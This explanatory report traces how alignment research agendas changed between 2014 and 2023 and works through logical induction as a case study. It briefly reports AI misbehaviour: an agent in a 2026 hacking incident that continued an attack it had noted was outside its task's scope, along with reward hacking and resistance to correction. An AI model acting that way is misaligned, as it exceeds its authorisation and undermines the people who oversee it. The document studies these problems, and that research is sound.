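# Which AI alignment research problems faded from agendas between 2014 and 2023, and why

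## What alignment research was about in 2014, and what it means for a problem to fade

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, or in line with human values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern behind it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they want. Organised research came much later, and since 2014 researchers have published agendas, which list the problems they think the field should work on. Problems on the early agendas included how a machine should reason about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, how it could safely rewrite its own program, and how to keep it from disturbing more of the world than its task required. By 2023 most such problems received less space on agendas or had disappeared from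 them, and problems with language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, had taken their place.

A problem can drop off a research agenda because somebody solved it, because everyone got stuck, or because the technology developed in a different direction. Telling these cases apart requires knowing something about the machine the early researchers had in mind, since many of their questions were about that machine.

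### The machine that researchers pictured in 2014

The first technical agenda came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They saw three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, specifying good goals formally, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct the inevitable mistakes in its first version. The agenda did not address any product on sale at the time. The field's name was also unsettled. In December 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom still wrote of "superintelligence control studies" in a paper that proposed some fallback methods for giving such systems values, in case the best methods proved too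 hard (Bostrom, 2014).

Soares and Fallenstein also set an unusual standard of proof. They did not consider apparent good behavior sufficient, however long the testing, because a capable search process finds solutions its designers never thought of. In their example, a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up the signals of nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory first, as in computer chess. Claude Shannon described perfect play in 1950 as a search through a tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers knew from his description what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate.

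The agent at the centre of this theory had three parts. A *utility function* assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, higher for better. A *world-model* is the agent's representation of its surroundings, from which it predicts what each action would lead to. A planner goes through the available actions and picks the one with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w), summed over all outcomes w

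Here P(w | a) is the probability, according to the world-model, that action *a* leads to outcome *w*, and U(w) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose a delivery agent scores an on-time parcel at 10 and a late one at 2. If its world-model assigns a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time by the motorway and 60 per cent by the back road, the expected utilities are 9.2 and 6.8, so it takes the motorway. This utility function omits pedestrians, so the agent has no reason to brake for them unless hitting one would delay the parcel. Much of the early worry about AI concerned the same problem on a larger scale.

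Researchers differed in how literally they took the picture of AI as a utility maximiser. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, took it as a forecast of a future design with a utility function over states of the world. They explicitly set aside the *reinforcement learning* agents of their day, which try out actions, receive a numerical reward and adjust their behaviour to get more of it. They argued that such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal and, because it had no model of itself, might never manage to improve its own hardware. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, treated the picture as a simplification, assuming expected-utility maximisers "for ease of analysis".

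A designer who supplies an AI's utility function has to write it out in full. In *Superintelligence*, the book that brought these concerns to a wide public, Bostrom (2014) imagined a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a term for happiness, so the programmer must define it, along with any other human concept used in the definition, such as enjoyment, in terms of mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

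In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein already thought it hopeless to write human values into a program by hand. They pointed out that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples, and they hoped that an agent might learn values in a similar way. Bostrom also listed reinforcement learning among the candidate methods. But in most of this work, the learning would take place inside an architecture that people had designed and understood, with a known place for the goals.

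Some readers objected at the time. *Superintelligence 20*, an early 2015 instalment of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who found it odd to assume that machines would master vision and the manipulation of people but find ethics almost impossible to acquire. He argued that a master manipulator would need to know what people consider moral. He suggested choosing some admirable people, now dead, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He conceded that this needed a machine with very powerful understanding, which did not exist. One participant in the group questioned a more basic assumption, asking why AI should fit the description of a utility maximiser better than human beings, who fit it poorly.

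### The systems that arrived

Developers went on to build AI systems using *deep learning*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains the method as follows. Data passes through layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by brain cells, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the network makes an error in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Over very many examples, the network learns to recognize useful patterns that no programmer described.

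A *language model* is a network of this kind that has learned from enormous quantities of text, mostly by predicting the next word. Learning from text contrasts sharply with the earlier picture of the programmer and the memory registers. The paper behind the GPT models came out in 2017, three years after Bostrom's book (Quillette, 2024). Wright (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that systems did better when they started with no linguistic knowledge. They ended up with plenty of it, he added, "but it wasn't put in by people".

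Predicting text is a different job from being useful, though. A model can be excellent at prediction and still invent facts or ignore what the user asked for. The remedy that developers settled on was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's model GPT-3 with the help of 40 contractors, in three steps:

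1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 trained on these to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. A separate network, the *reward model*, learned from the rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer and to express the prediction as a number.
3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, this time without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

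The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the tuned models made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

The reward model provides a number to maximise, but it does a different job from a utility function. It shapes the weights during training, and the finished model then runs without it. Whatever goals the finished model has, if "goals" is the right word, are somewhere in those weights, and nobody specified them directly.

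The meaning of "aligned" had also changed. Ouyang and colleagues used it to mean acting on the user's intentions, including unstated ones such as not wanting to be misled. They added that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mainly their contractors and researchers, rather than to broader "human values". This aim was more modest than that of 2014, and it was judged by a different standard, whether people preferred the model's answers. Success by this measure may or may not bear on the older problems, so one has to check each problem separately.

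Part of the old picture then became relevant again. Developers now run language models as *agents*, connecting them to tools such as a web browser or file system and letting them work towards a goal that the user states in ordinary language. They also train models with rewards based on checking their results, for instance in mathematics and programming. Großmann cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. One of the agents noted that the attack lay outside the intended scope of its task, and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". It had the same fault as the delivery agent, pursuing its task by means nobody wanted, even though no programmer had given it a utility function.

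It is harder to say whether such systems plan in the 2014 sense. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2018 system, PlaNet, that is close to the old design except that it learned its parts from data. One model predicts how the world will change and another predicts reward. To choose an action, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, estimates the total reward and refines the best candidates. A language model has no parts designated for these tasks. It could still represent outcomes and plans implicitly in its weights, and Ngo and colleagues called the extent to which networks do this an important open question. They had some evidence that learned systems can acquire the ingredients of planning. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess concepts such as king safety, which engineers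 had written by hand into a rival program, Stockfish.

### Five things that can happen to a problem

A problem faded if early agendas listed it separately and agendas from 2021 to 2023 either left it out or reduced it to a sub-point of something else. What happened to the problem itself is a separate question with five possible answers.

| Outcome | What happened | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
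| Solved | Someone found a result that meets the standard of the original problem statement. | Put the result next to the first statement of the problem. Does it answer that question, or an easier one? |
| Dissolved | The problem presupposed a kind of AI system that nobody built, so the question no longer arises. | Name the presupposition. Do current systems really lack it? |
| Absorbed | Researchers still study the same question, under another name or inside a larger problem. | Would an answer to the new question also answer the old one? |
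| Stalled | People worked on the problem and stopped for want of progress, leaving it open. | Find the attempts. Did the people who made them give up? |
| Neglected | The problem still applies and researchers could work on it, but few do, for reasons other than its merits. | Name a workable next step. Is hardly anyone taking it? |

Soares and Fallenstein wanted idealised solutions in Shannon's sense, so an algorithm far too slow for any real computer could fully solve one of their problems. It would be wrong to mark such a result down for being useless to engineers or to credit it with making any existing system safer.

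"Dissolved" is the verdict to be most suspicious of, because it is easy to infer that the problems of the machine imagined in 2014 never arrived because the machine didn't. Soares and Fallenstein addressed this objection in a section titled "What If This Work is Irrelevant?", where they replied that any work done in advance carries this risk and that starting late would be worse. In a revised version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), they made the stronger claim that the problems would arise for almost any sufficiently advanced AI. If that is right, very few of them should dissolve. Bostrom's example shows why it is necessary to name the presupposition that a problem depended on. RLHF has no step at which anyone defines happiness in terms of memory registers, so that difficulty has gone, but whether the model ends up promoting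 what its makers meant by happiness remains a question, because it never depended on the registers.

A shared name or a resemblance between two problems doesn't prove that one was "absorbed" into the other, and a new name doesn't prove that the work changed. According to a 2016 note in *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI changed its agenda's title to distinguish it from a parallel agenda on machine learning. The retitled agenda was revised but still covered six research topics in the same three groups. The word "alignment", however, stayed in use while its meaning shifted.

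Stalled and neglected problems are both open questions that nobody is working on, and only their history distinguishes them. A stalled problem should have papers reporting attempts that fell short, and ideally a statement from someone who stopped working on it. Neglect is harder to establish, because it requires an argument that the untried approach would work and some other explanation for why nobody pursued it, such as funding or fashion.

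One problem can also have two outcomes at once. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agenda asked for a rule that tells a warehouse robot when to stop and consult its supervisor. A few years later, a mathematician proves that the best rule is to ask whenever the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of an interruption, provided the robot knows both costs. This solves the formal half of the problem, and would fully answer an agenda that asked only for the ideal rule. But real robots don't know the costs. A season of record-keeping in a few warehouses would produce decent estimates, but the work is dull, unprofitable and hard to publish, so nobody does it, and the practical half is neglected. Anyone who looked only at later agendas would find the problem missing and might conclude either that it was solved or that the field had dropped it, though each conclusion is true of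 only one half.

### Why 2014 and 2023

Neither date is a sharp boundary. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote about the utility functions of future machines two years before the first agenda, and Wiener did so half a century before that. But *Superintelligence* appeared in summer 2014 and the MIRI agenda in December. Together they gave the field a widely read statement of the danger and a list of technical problems stated precisely enough that people could check years later whether they had been solved.

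The period ends in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Ngo and colleagues had complained in 2022 that most arguments about the risks of advanced AI still rested on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, with little connection to modern machine learning. By 2023, researchers writing agendas could see what sort of system they had to deal with, and so could governments, which met in Britain that year for an AI Safety Summit. Ending in 2023 also leaves three years of later research to check this report's verdicts against. That check matters because most people in 2023 knew language models as chatbots that answered one question at a time, which made problems about machines that pursue goals over long periods easier to call obsolete than they are now.

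## Which problems each agenda listed, 2014 to 2023

To find out which problems faded, one has to lay the agendas side by side, and they don't line up neatly. Their authors wrote for different readers, chose broad headings or narrow ones, and sometimes had several names for one problem. Ten problems from the early agendas are worth following:

- **Logical uncertainty:** how to be uncertain about what follows from facts one already has, such as a distant digit of pi.
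- **Self-modification:** how an agent can safely rewrite itself or build a successor. MIRI studied this as *Vingean reflection*, which means reasoning reliably about an agent smarter than oneself without predicting each of its actions.
- **Decision theory:** what makes one action the best available, for instance when other agents can predict the choice.
- **Naturalized induction:** how to learn about a world that contains the learner.
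- **Ontology identification:** how to locate the things a goal refers to inside a world-model that may describe the world in other terms.
- **Value learning:** how a system can infer what people want from data.
- **Side effects, or low impact:** how to stop a system from changing things that its task did not call for.
- **Mild optimisation:** how to make a system pursue a goal well enough and then stop.
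- **Safe exploration:** how to learn by trial and error without disastrous errors.
- **Corrigibility:** how to build a system that does not resist correction or shutdown.

Four more problems act as controls: reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designer did not intend), scalable oversight (supervising a system when careful human judgement is scarce), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a network) and robustness (behaving well on data unlike the training data). Researchers were still working on all four in 2023, so how often the agendas left them out gives an idea of how reliably a missing heading indicates that a problem had faded.

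### Six lists from 2014 to 2018

MIRI's first agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, covered six topics: four on reliable reasoning and action, one on tolerating programmers' mistakes and one on specifying values. It named 14 technical problems, eight of them under the first four topics. Soares and Fallenstein expected some readers to find this lopsided. They admitted that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory, and that a more intuitive list might have put more weight on constraining AI systems or having them learn values.

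*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) listed a much broader range of problems, including labour markets, autonomous weapons and privacy. It drew on a conference about the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. It grouped the computer science problems under four headings: verification ("Did I build the system right?"), validity ("Did I build the right system?"), security, and control ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"). Most of MIRI's problems appeared as examples under these headings, with self-modification under verification, logical uncertainty under validity and corrigibility under control.

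Two more lists came out in the summer of 2016, within weeks of each other. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) for people who build machine-learning systems. They covered only accidents, and thought that talk of superintelligent agents could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They chose five problems that were ready for experiments and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is faster (side effects), or shut its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away something valuable because it cannot ask people about every object (scalable oversight), try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (safe exploration), or use its office methods on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (robustness).

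The other list was MIRI's second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), which asked what would go wrong with systems built roughly like those of 2016 but far more capable. Three of its eight topics were ways to keep people closer to the system's decisions, for example by having the system notice when its training data leaves a question open and ask about it. The other five were meant to make a system safer when nobody is supervising it. The agenda sought strong guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period. It left the design of highly reliable agents to the 2014 agenda, where it was the largest part.

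*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a DeepMind paper, illustrated eight problems with small games on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. In each game the agent sees a reward, while a second score, hidden from the agent, measures what the researchers want it to do. For four of the problems the two scores differ, for example because a designer has left something out of the reward. For the other four they agree, and the difficulty is something else, such as a test environment that differs from the training one. Two reinforcement learning agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed. Leike and colleagues had expected this, because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with the problem.

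The last of the six, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), is a survey of problems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Everitt, Lea and Hutter found seven clusters of problems: value specification, reliability, corrigibility, security, safe learning, intelligibility and societal consequences. They added five "less obvious" problems that had received less attention, one of which included logical uncertainty. They also wrote that several later agendas tried to bring MIRI's sometimes "lofty" problems down to concrete machine learning, and that in a 2017 agenda from Berkeley the connection to AGI had "all but vanished".

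### The comparison

In the table, "own" means that the problem is one of the document's main items, "part" means that the document poses it within another item, and a dash means that the document does not pose it. Passing mentions do not count, nor do techniques used to solve something else.

| Problem | Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Russell and colleagues, 2015 | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | Leike and colleagues, 2017 | Everitt and colleagues, 2018 |
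|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | own | part | – | – | – | part |
| Self-modification | own | part | – | – | own | part |
| Decision theory | own | part | – | – | – | part |
| Naturalized induction | part | part | – | – | – | part |
| Ontology identification | part | – | – | part | – | – |
| Value learning | own | part | part | part | – | own |
| Side effects | part | part | own | own | own | part |
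| Mild optimisation | – | – | – | own | – | part |
| Safe exploration | – | – | own | – | own | part |
| Corrigibility | part | part | part | part | own | own |
| *Control:* reward hacking | part | part | own | part | own | part |
| *Control:* scalable oversight | – | – | own | own | – | part |
| *Control:* interpretability | – | – | – | part | – | own |
| *Control:* robustness | part | part | own | own | own | part |

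Some of these marks are judgement calls. Amodei and colleagues noted that MIRI had studied two topics they also touched on, the embedding of an agent in its environment and counterfactual reasoning. Their cells for naturalized induction and decision theory still have dashes, because they were asking different questions, namely how an agent might tamper with the circuits that compute its reward and how a model copes with new data. Russell and colleagues asked how learned human concepts would carry over to radically new situations, which is close to ontology identification but fits robustness better. Taylor and colleagues hoped in passing for systems that would not try to modify themselves. Reversing all these decisions would change four of the 60 cells for the ten problems, and none of the "own" marks.

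Those 60 cells contain 14 "own" marks, 23 "part" marks and 23 dashes. Logical uncertainty and decision theory were main items only in 2014. Naturalized induction and ontology identification were never main items, but Soares and Fallenstein named and formally stated each one, which is enough to treat them as listed problems. Mild optimisation was a main item only in MIRI's second agenda. Side effects and corrigibility appear in all six documents, and corrigibility became more prominent over these years.

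MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced its second agenda, includes a chart matching items across MIRI's two agendas and the list by Amodei and colleagues. The chart treats "impact measures" from the 2016 agenda as another name for what the 2014 agenda called "domesticity", and marks both as roughly similar to side effects. Decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection have no counterpart on either of the newer lists, which agrees with the dashes in the table.

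Agendas sometimes used similar names for different problems. Self-modification was a main item for Leike and colleagues in 2017, and they tested it with a game in which an agent on its way to a gold coin can drink whisky for a small extra reward, after which most of its moves are random. A safe agent learns to walk around the whisky. Learning this doesn't help with the earlier problem that Soares and Fallenstein had raised, which was how an agent could come to trust a successor smarter than itself. The difference was smaller for oversight. Amodei and colleagues were concerned that human feedback is expensive, whereas Taylor and colleagues were concerned that a complex system might deceive the person giving feedback, even if the feedback was cheap.

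The six documents are also not fully independent. Paul Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, and Taylor and colleagues thanked him for seeding many of the ideas in their agenda. Tom Everitt worked on the gridworlds before covering them in his survey. A problem could easily appear on three lists because one well-connected researcher found it interesting.

### What a dash means

A dash can mark a problem that researchers considered important but left out. Leike and colleagues said they omitted interpretability, scalable oversight and reward learning because these were harder to turn into games on a grid, not because they were unimportant. Soares and Fallenstein called methods for verifying programs "absolutely crucial" but left them out, mainly because many others were already working on them.

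In July 2016, logical uncertainty was missing from both new lists, which were aimed at machine learning. Yet that month MIRI planned to keep spending about half its time on the old agenda, and said it would soon announce "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty". Everitt and colleagues later called the resulting theory impressive, in the survey that placed the problem among the less noticed ones.

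MIRI described the difference between its first agenda and that of Amodei and colleagues as one of strategy. MIRI started with the long-term problems that people understood least, because it expected these to need the most work and to be the most likely to change the overall picture. Amodei and colleagues started with the long-term problems that applied most to existing systems, because these were easiest to connect to what AI researchers already did. Neither strategy implies that the problems left for later are unimportant. But the second gives graduate students in machine learning problems they can start on right away, so it is unsurprising that more people followed it.

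The breadth of a document's headings also affects which problems appear as main headings. Russell and colleagues discussed seven of the ten problems but gave none of them a main heading, because they used so few. Their column shows problems that were grouped under broader questions within about a year of MIRI publishing them. Counting only headings would make the whole MIRI agenda look abandoned by 2015.

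### The lists of 2018 to 2023

MIRI kept working on its mathematical problems after the others had moved on. In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant regrouped these problems around agents that are part of the world they reason about, under four headings: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction went under world-models. Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility went under delegation, which is about how an agent can hand its goals to a more capable one. Only decision theory still had its own heading, but nearly all the content was familiar from the 2014 agenda.

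Academic lists varied in length. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch, who had helped write MIRI's second agenda, and David Krueger, set out 29 research directions, including corrigibility and preference learning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) had four main headings: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (spotting them), alignment (steering a system) and systemic safety (dealing with hazards in how people deploy it). A 2023 survey of alignment by Ji and colleagues used a different set of four: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Value learning and corrigibility fit within these broad headings, but logical uncertainty is harder to place.

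The AI companies published plans for their own research teams in 2023. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March, listed six directions:

- mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into parts that people can understand;
- scalable oversight;
- process-oriented learning, which rewards a system for how it goes about a task instead of for the result;
- understanding how models generalise from their training;
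- testing for dangerous failure modes;
- societal impacts and evaluations.

OpenAI's superalignment plan followed in July. OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as good as a person, and have it do much of the remaining work. The plan listed scalable oversight, generalisation, robustness, automated interpretability and adversarial testing. Adversarial testing meant deliberately training misaligned models to check whether the methods would detect them.

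None of the ten problems has a main heading in either company's plan or in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Two of the controls, interpretability and scalable oversight, were absent from the lists of 2014 and 2015, but each company named both in 2023.

Reward hacking was a main item in 2016 and 2017, but neither company gave it a heading in 2023. By then the problem applied more widely than ever, because the companies were using RLHF to train their chatbots on learned reward functions, which Amodei and colleagues had warned could be open to hacking. The missing heading may reflect how the companies organised their work, but it is very weak evidence that they had finished with the problem, and the same caution applies to other problems that lost their headings.

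Researchers were still working on corrigibility and ontology identification in late 2023, although both problems had dropped out of the companies' plans. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong at that time, tried to cover every active line of work, and its section on theory had subheadings for both.

The 2025 lists do not reverse the trend. Anthropic's recommended research directions, from January 2025, covered evaluating capabilities and alignment, studying models' reasoning, controlling untrusted models, scalable oversight, and robustness to attack. None of the ten problems had its own heading. The Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities from the same year, had just three main areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. These areas are so broad that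 almost any problem could fall under them without being named.

Two groups of problems left the lists, several years apart. Logical uncertainty, decision theory and naturalized induction disappeared from the machine-learning lists in 2016, before anyone had built a GPT model, so language models cannot have been the original reason. Side effects and safe exploration became main items that same year. Both concern an agent that learns by trial and error in an environment it can damage, like the cleaning robot, and they lost their headings once researchers were mostly studying systems that had learned from text.

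### Counting papers instead of headings

Agendas record what people thought others should work on, but a few studies have measured what researchers actually wrote. *AI Safety: State of the Field Through Quantitative Lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found that research activity had risen markedly since 2015. When a field grows quickly, a topic's share of the research can shrink even if no researchers leave it.

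In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner and colleagues analyzed 707 papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work. They used a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects, and an algorithm to sort the texts into five clusters. The largest cluster, which they called "alignment foundations", had 988 items. It was also the oldest, and a small number of authors had written much of it. Theoretical work was therefore still prominent on the forum when it had almost disappeared from the lists of problems for machine-learning researchers. However, a topic that depends on a few prolific people can shrink drastically when two or three of them change their minds or their jobs.

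The conferences look very different. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They wanted to know whether safety research deals with racism against Black people, and found that it almost never does. Their data are useful here because they sorted all the papers by subject, using a language model to assign each one, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They also divided the safety papers into subfields, including *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and action for agents with limited computing power.

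By this count, agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. That looks like a collapse, but the number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 in the same period:

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Agent foundations, share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations, number of papers | 6 | 8 |
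| Agent foundations, per 10,000 papers of all kinds | 8.6 | 4.0 |

The last two rows follow from the others, since 17.6 per cent of 34 is six papers and 0.6 per cent of 1,282 is about eight. Agent foundations' share fell sharply even though its number of papers rose slightly. To keep its share, it would have needed about 226 papers in 2025.

The counts of six and eight are no evidence that researchers gave up on agent foundations. The share is a better guide to what a newcomer to AI safety is likely to work on, which is almost certainly something other than agent foundations. The bottom row lies between these two measures. The conferences nearly tripled in size, and agent foundations shrank by about half relative to everything they accepted.

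The 2020 share is based on only six papers. If the language model had put one more or one fewer paper in this subfield, the share would have been 20.6 or 14.7 per cent. The 2025 count could also be wrong, because there were so many safety papers that year that mislabelling one in every 200 would affect about six papers, nearly as many as the subfield contains. It would be unwise to conclude that agent foundations grew by a third, and we can say only that it was tiny in both years.

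The definition of safety adds to the uncertainty. Silva and Oduro counted a paper as safety research if its main focus was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse or loss of control, and they assigned each paper to only one class. A theorem about logical uncertainty might well be classed as general machine learning if the paper's abstract never mentions powerful AI, and a paper on side effects in a simulated robot might be classed as reliability. Silva and Oduro also report that 94 per cent of the papers in the safety class rely on automated metrics, which don't apply to a proof about ideal reasoners.

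Much of the older work never went to these conferences. Soares and Fallenstein referred readers mostly to MIRI's own reports for discussion of their technical problems. The first paper on corrigibility appeared at a workshop, and Silva and Oduro included only main programmes. Orseau and Armstrong's early paper on interrupting agents safely went to a conference on uncertainty in AI that is not among Silva and Oduro's ten. The count also excludes forum posts, which made up three quarters of the texts that Kirchner and colleagues collected.

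Another limitation is that the count starts in 2020. The two new lists of 2016 had already left out decision theory and logical uncertainty, and in 2018 Everitt and colleagues described logical uncertainty as comparatively neglected. The count would miss any fall in the number of papers on these problems between 2016 and 2020.

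## Reasoning under logical uncertainty

Two years after MIRI put logical uncertainty on its first agenda, its researchers published an algorithm that readers can compare with the original problem statement. This makes logical uncertainty an unusually good case for checking whether a problem disappeared from research agendas because someone had solved it.

Soares and Fallenstein introduced the problem with the example of a ball dropped into a closed box. The ball passes through a Rube Goldberg machine (an overcomplicated chain of ramps, levers and pulleys) and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is inside can use probability theory to estimate where the ball will come out. Someone who knows which machine it is, but can't work through all its steps, may be just as unsure. Probability theory can't represent that person's doubt, because it assumes *logical omniscience*,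 meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit of pi to show where the assumption comes from. Under one law of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. In logic, every statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give a 7 a probability of one in ten, but the law requires them to be as certain of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2.

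MIRI cared about logical uncertainty because it expected a smarter-than-human agent to face it in almost all its reasoning. An agent can rarely compute all the consequences of a plan or program it is considering. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the simple example of choosing between two programs to sort a particular set of data. Running both would show which is faster, but would defeat the purpose of choosing.

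### What the agenda asked for

Soares and Fallenstein narrowed the problem to assigning probabilities to sentences in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. This excludes less than it seems to, since one can write an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the ball comes out of the top chute. They then posed two technical problems.

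One problem on the agenda was called "impossible possibilities". A person who wonders whether a given digit of pi is a 7 has to consider both answers, although one of them is logically impossible. In the standard treatment, a possibility is a complete theory, which marks every sentence true or false without contradicting itself, and probability is spread over such theories. Only a reasoner with unlimited time could tell which theories are free of contradictions. A limited reasoner can keep any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far, and discard it when a contradiction turns up. The research problem was how such a reasoner could approximate the unlimited one.

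The other problem was choosing a "logical prior", the initial weights a reasoner gives to complete theories. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic leaves some sentences undecided, so many complete theories are compatible with it. The goal was to find a satisfactory prior that a bounded reasoner could approximate. According to the agenda, nobody yet knew which properties were desirable in a logical prior, or which were possible.

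MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced a theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski had worked out at a workshop in July 2013. One might want a reasoner who sees more and more confirming cases of a generalisation, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to approach certainty about it if the generalisation is true. Sawin and Demski proved that any computable method that does this and meets some plausible consistency conditions will end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true sentences of a slightly more complex form, which say that for every number there is another number with some property, as in "for every number there is a larger prime". A prior that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had proposed in 2013 looked attractive, but the theorem implied that no program could even approximate it.

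The goal was poorly defined, and part of it was unattainable. MIRI's *New report* (January 2015), which introduced the agenda's supporting paper on logical uncertainty, still stated that no satisfactory theory existed.

### From two partial answers to one

MIRI's researchers started with small tests. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) proposed that a method should, at a minimum, assign the right probabilities to the first digits of numbers in a certain sequence when it has no time to calculate them. The test is named after Benford's law, the observation that the first digit of many kinds of numbers is 1 about 30 per cent of the time.

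By spring 2016 MIRI had two separate algorithms. One detected logical relations between claims. If a program can't output both an odd and an even number, the probabilities of "odd" and "even" should add up to no more than 1, even before anyone runs the program. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) defined this requirement precisely for the finite stages of reasoning, because a guarantee about the infinite limit implies little about them. The other algorithm detected frequencies, for example that about a tenth of the digits of pi are 7s. Neither algorithm helped with the other's task, and MIRI described the two as "quite difficult to reconcile". *Logical Induction*, published that September, handled both tasks with a single criterion.

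### How logical induction works

"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market and requires that nobody can get rich by trading against them.

1. A *deductive process* publishes theorems, a few more each day. On day *n*, for instance, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.
2. Each sentence has a *price* between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. Prices may change every day.
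3. *Traders* are programs that look at the prices so far and order shares to buy or sell. They must be efficiently computable, which means that the time they need to produce their strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The size of their orders must also vary smoothly with the prices, without sudden jumps.
4. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a floor and its possible gains have no ceiling. To check this, one values its shares in every assignment of true and false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out.
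5. The *logical induction criterion* says that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Any sequence of prices that satisfies it is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the market always sells "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has spent $50 on shares that are worth $100. After that, the trader makes 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market, and these prices fail the criterion.

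A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine two sentences that have no proof, at least one of which must be true. A trader who buys ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents spends $5. Once the deductive process shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10. A market that kept offering those prices would lose money without limit.

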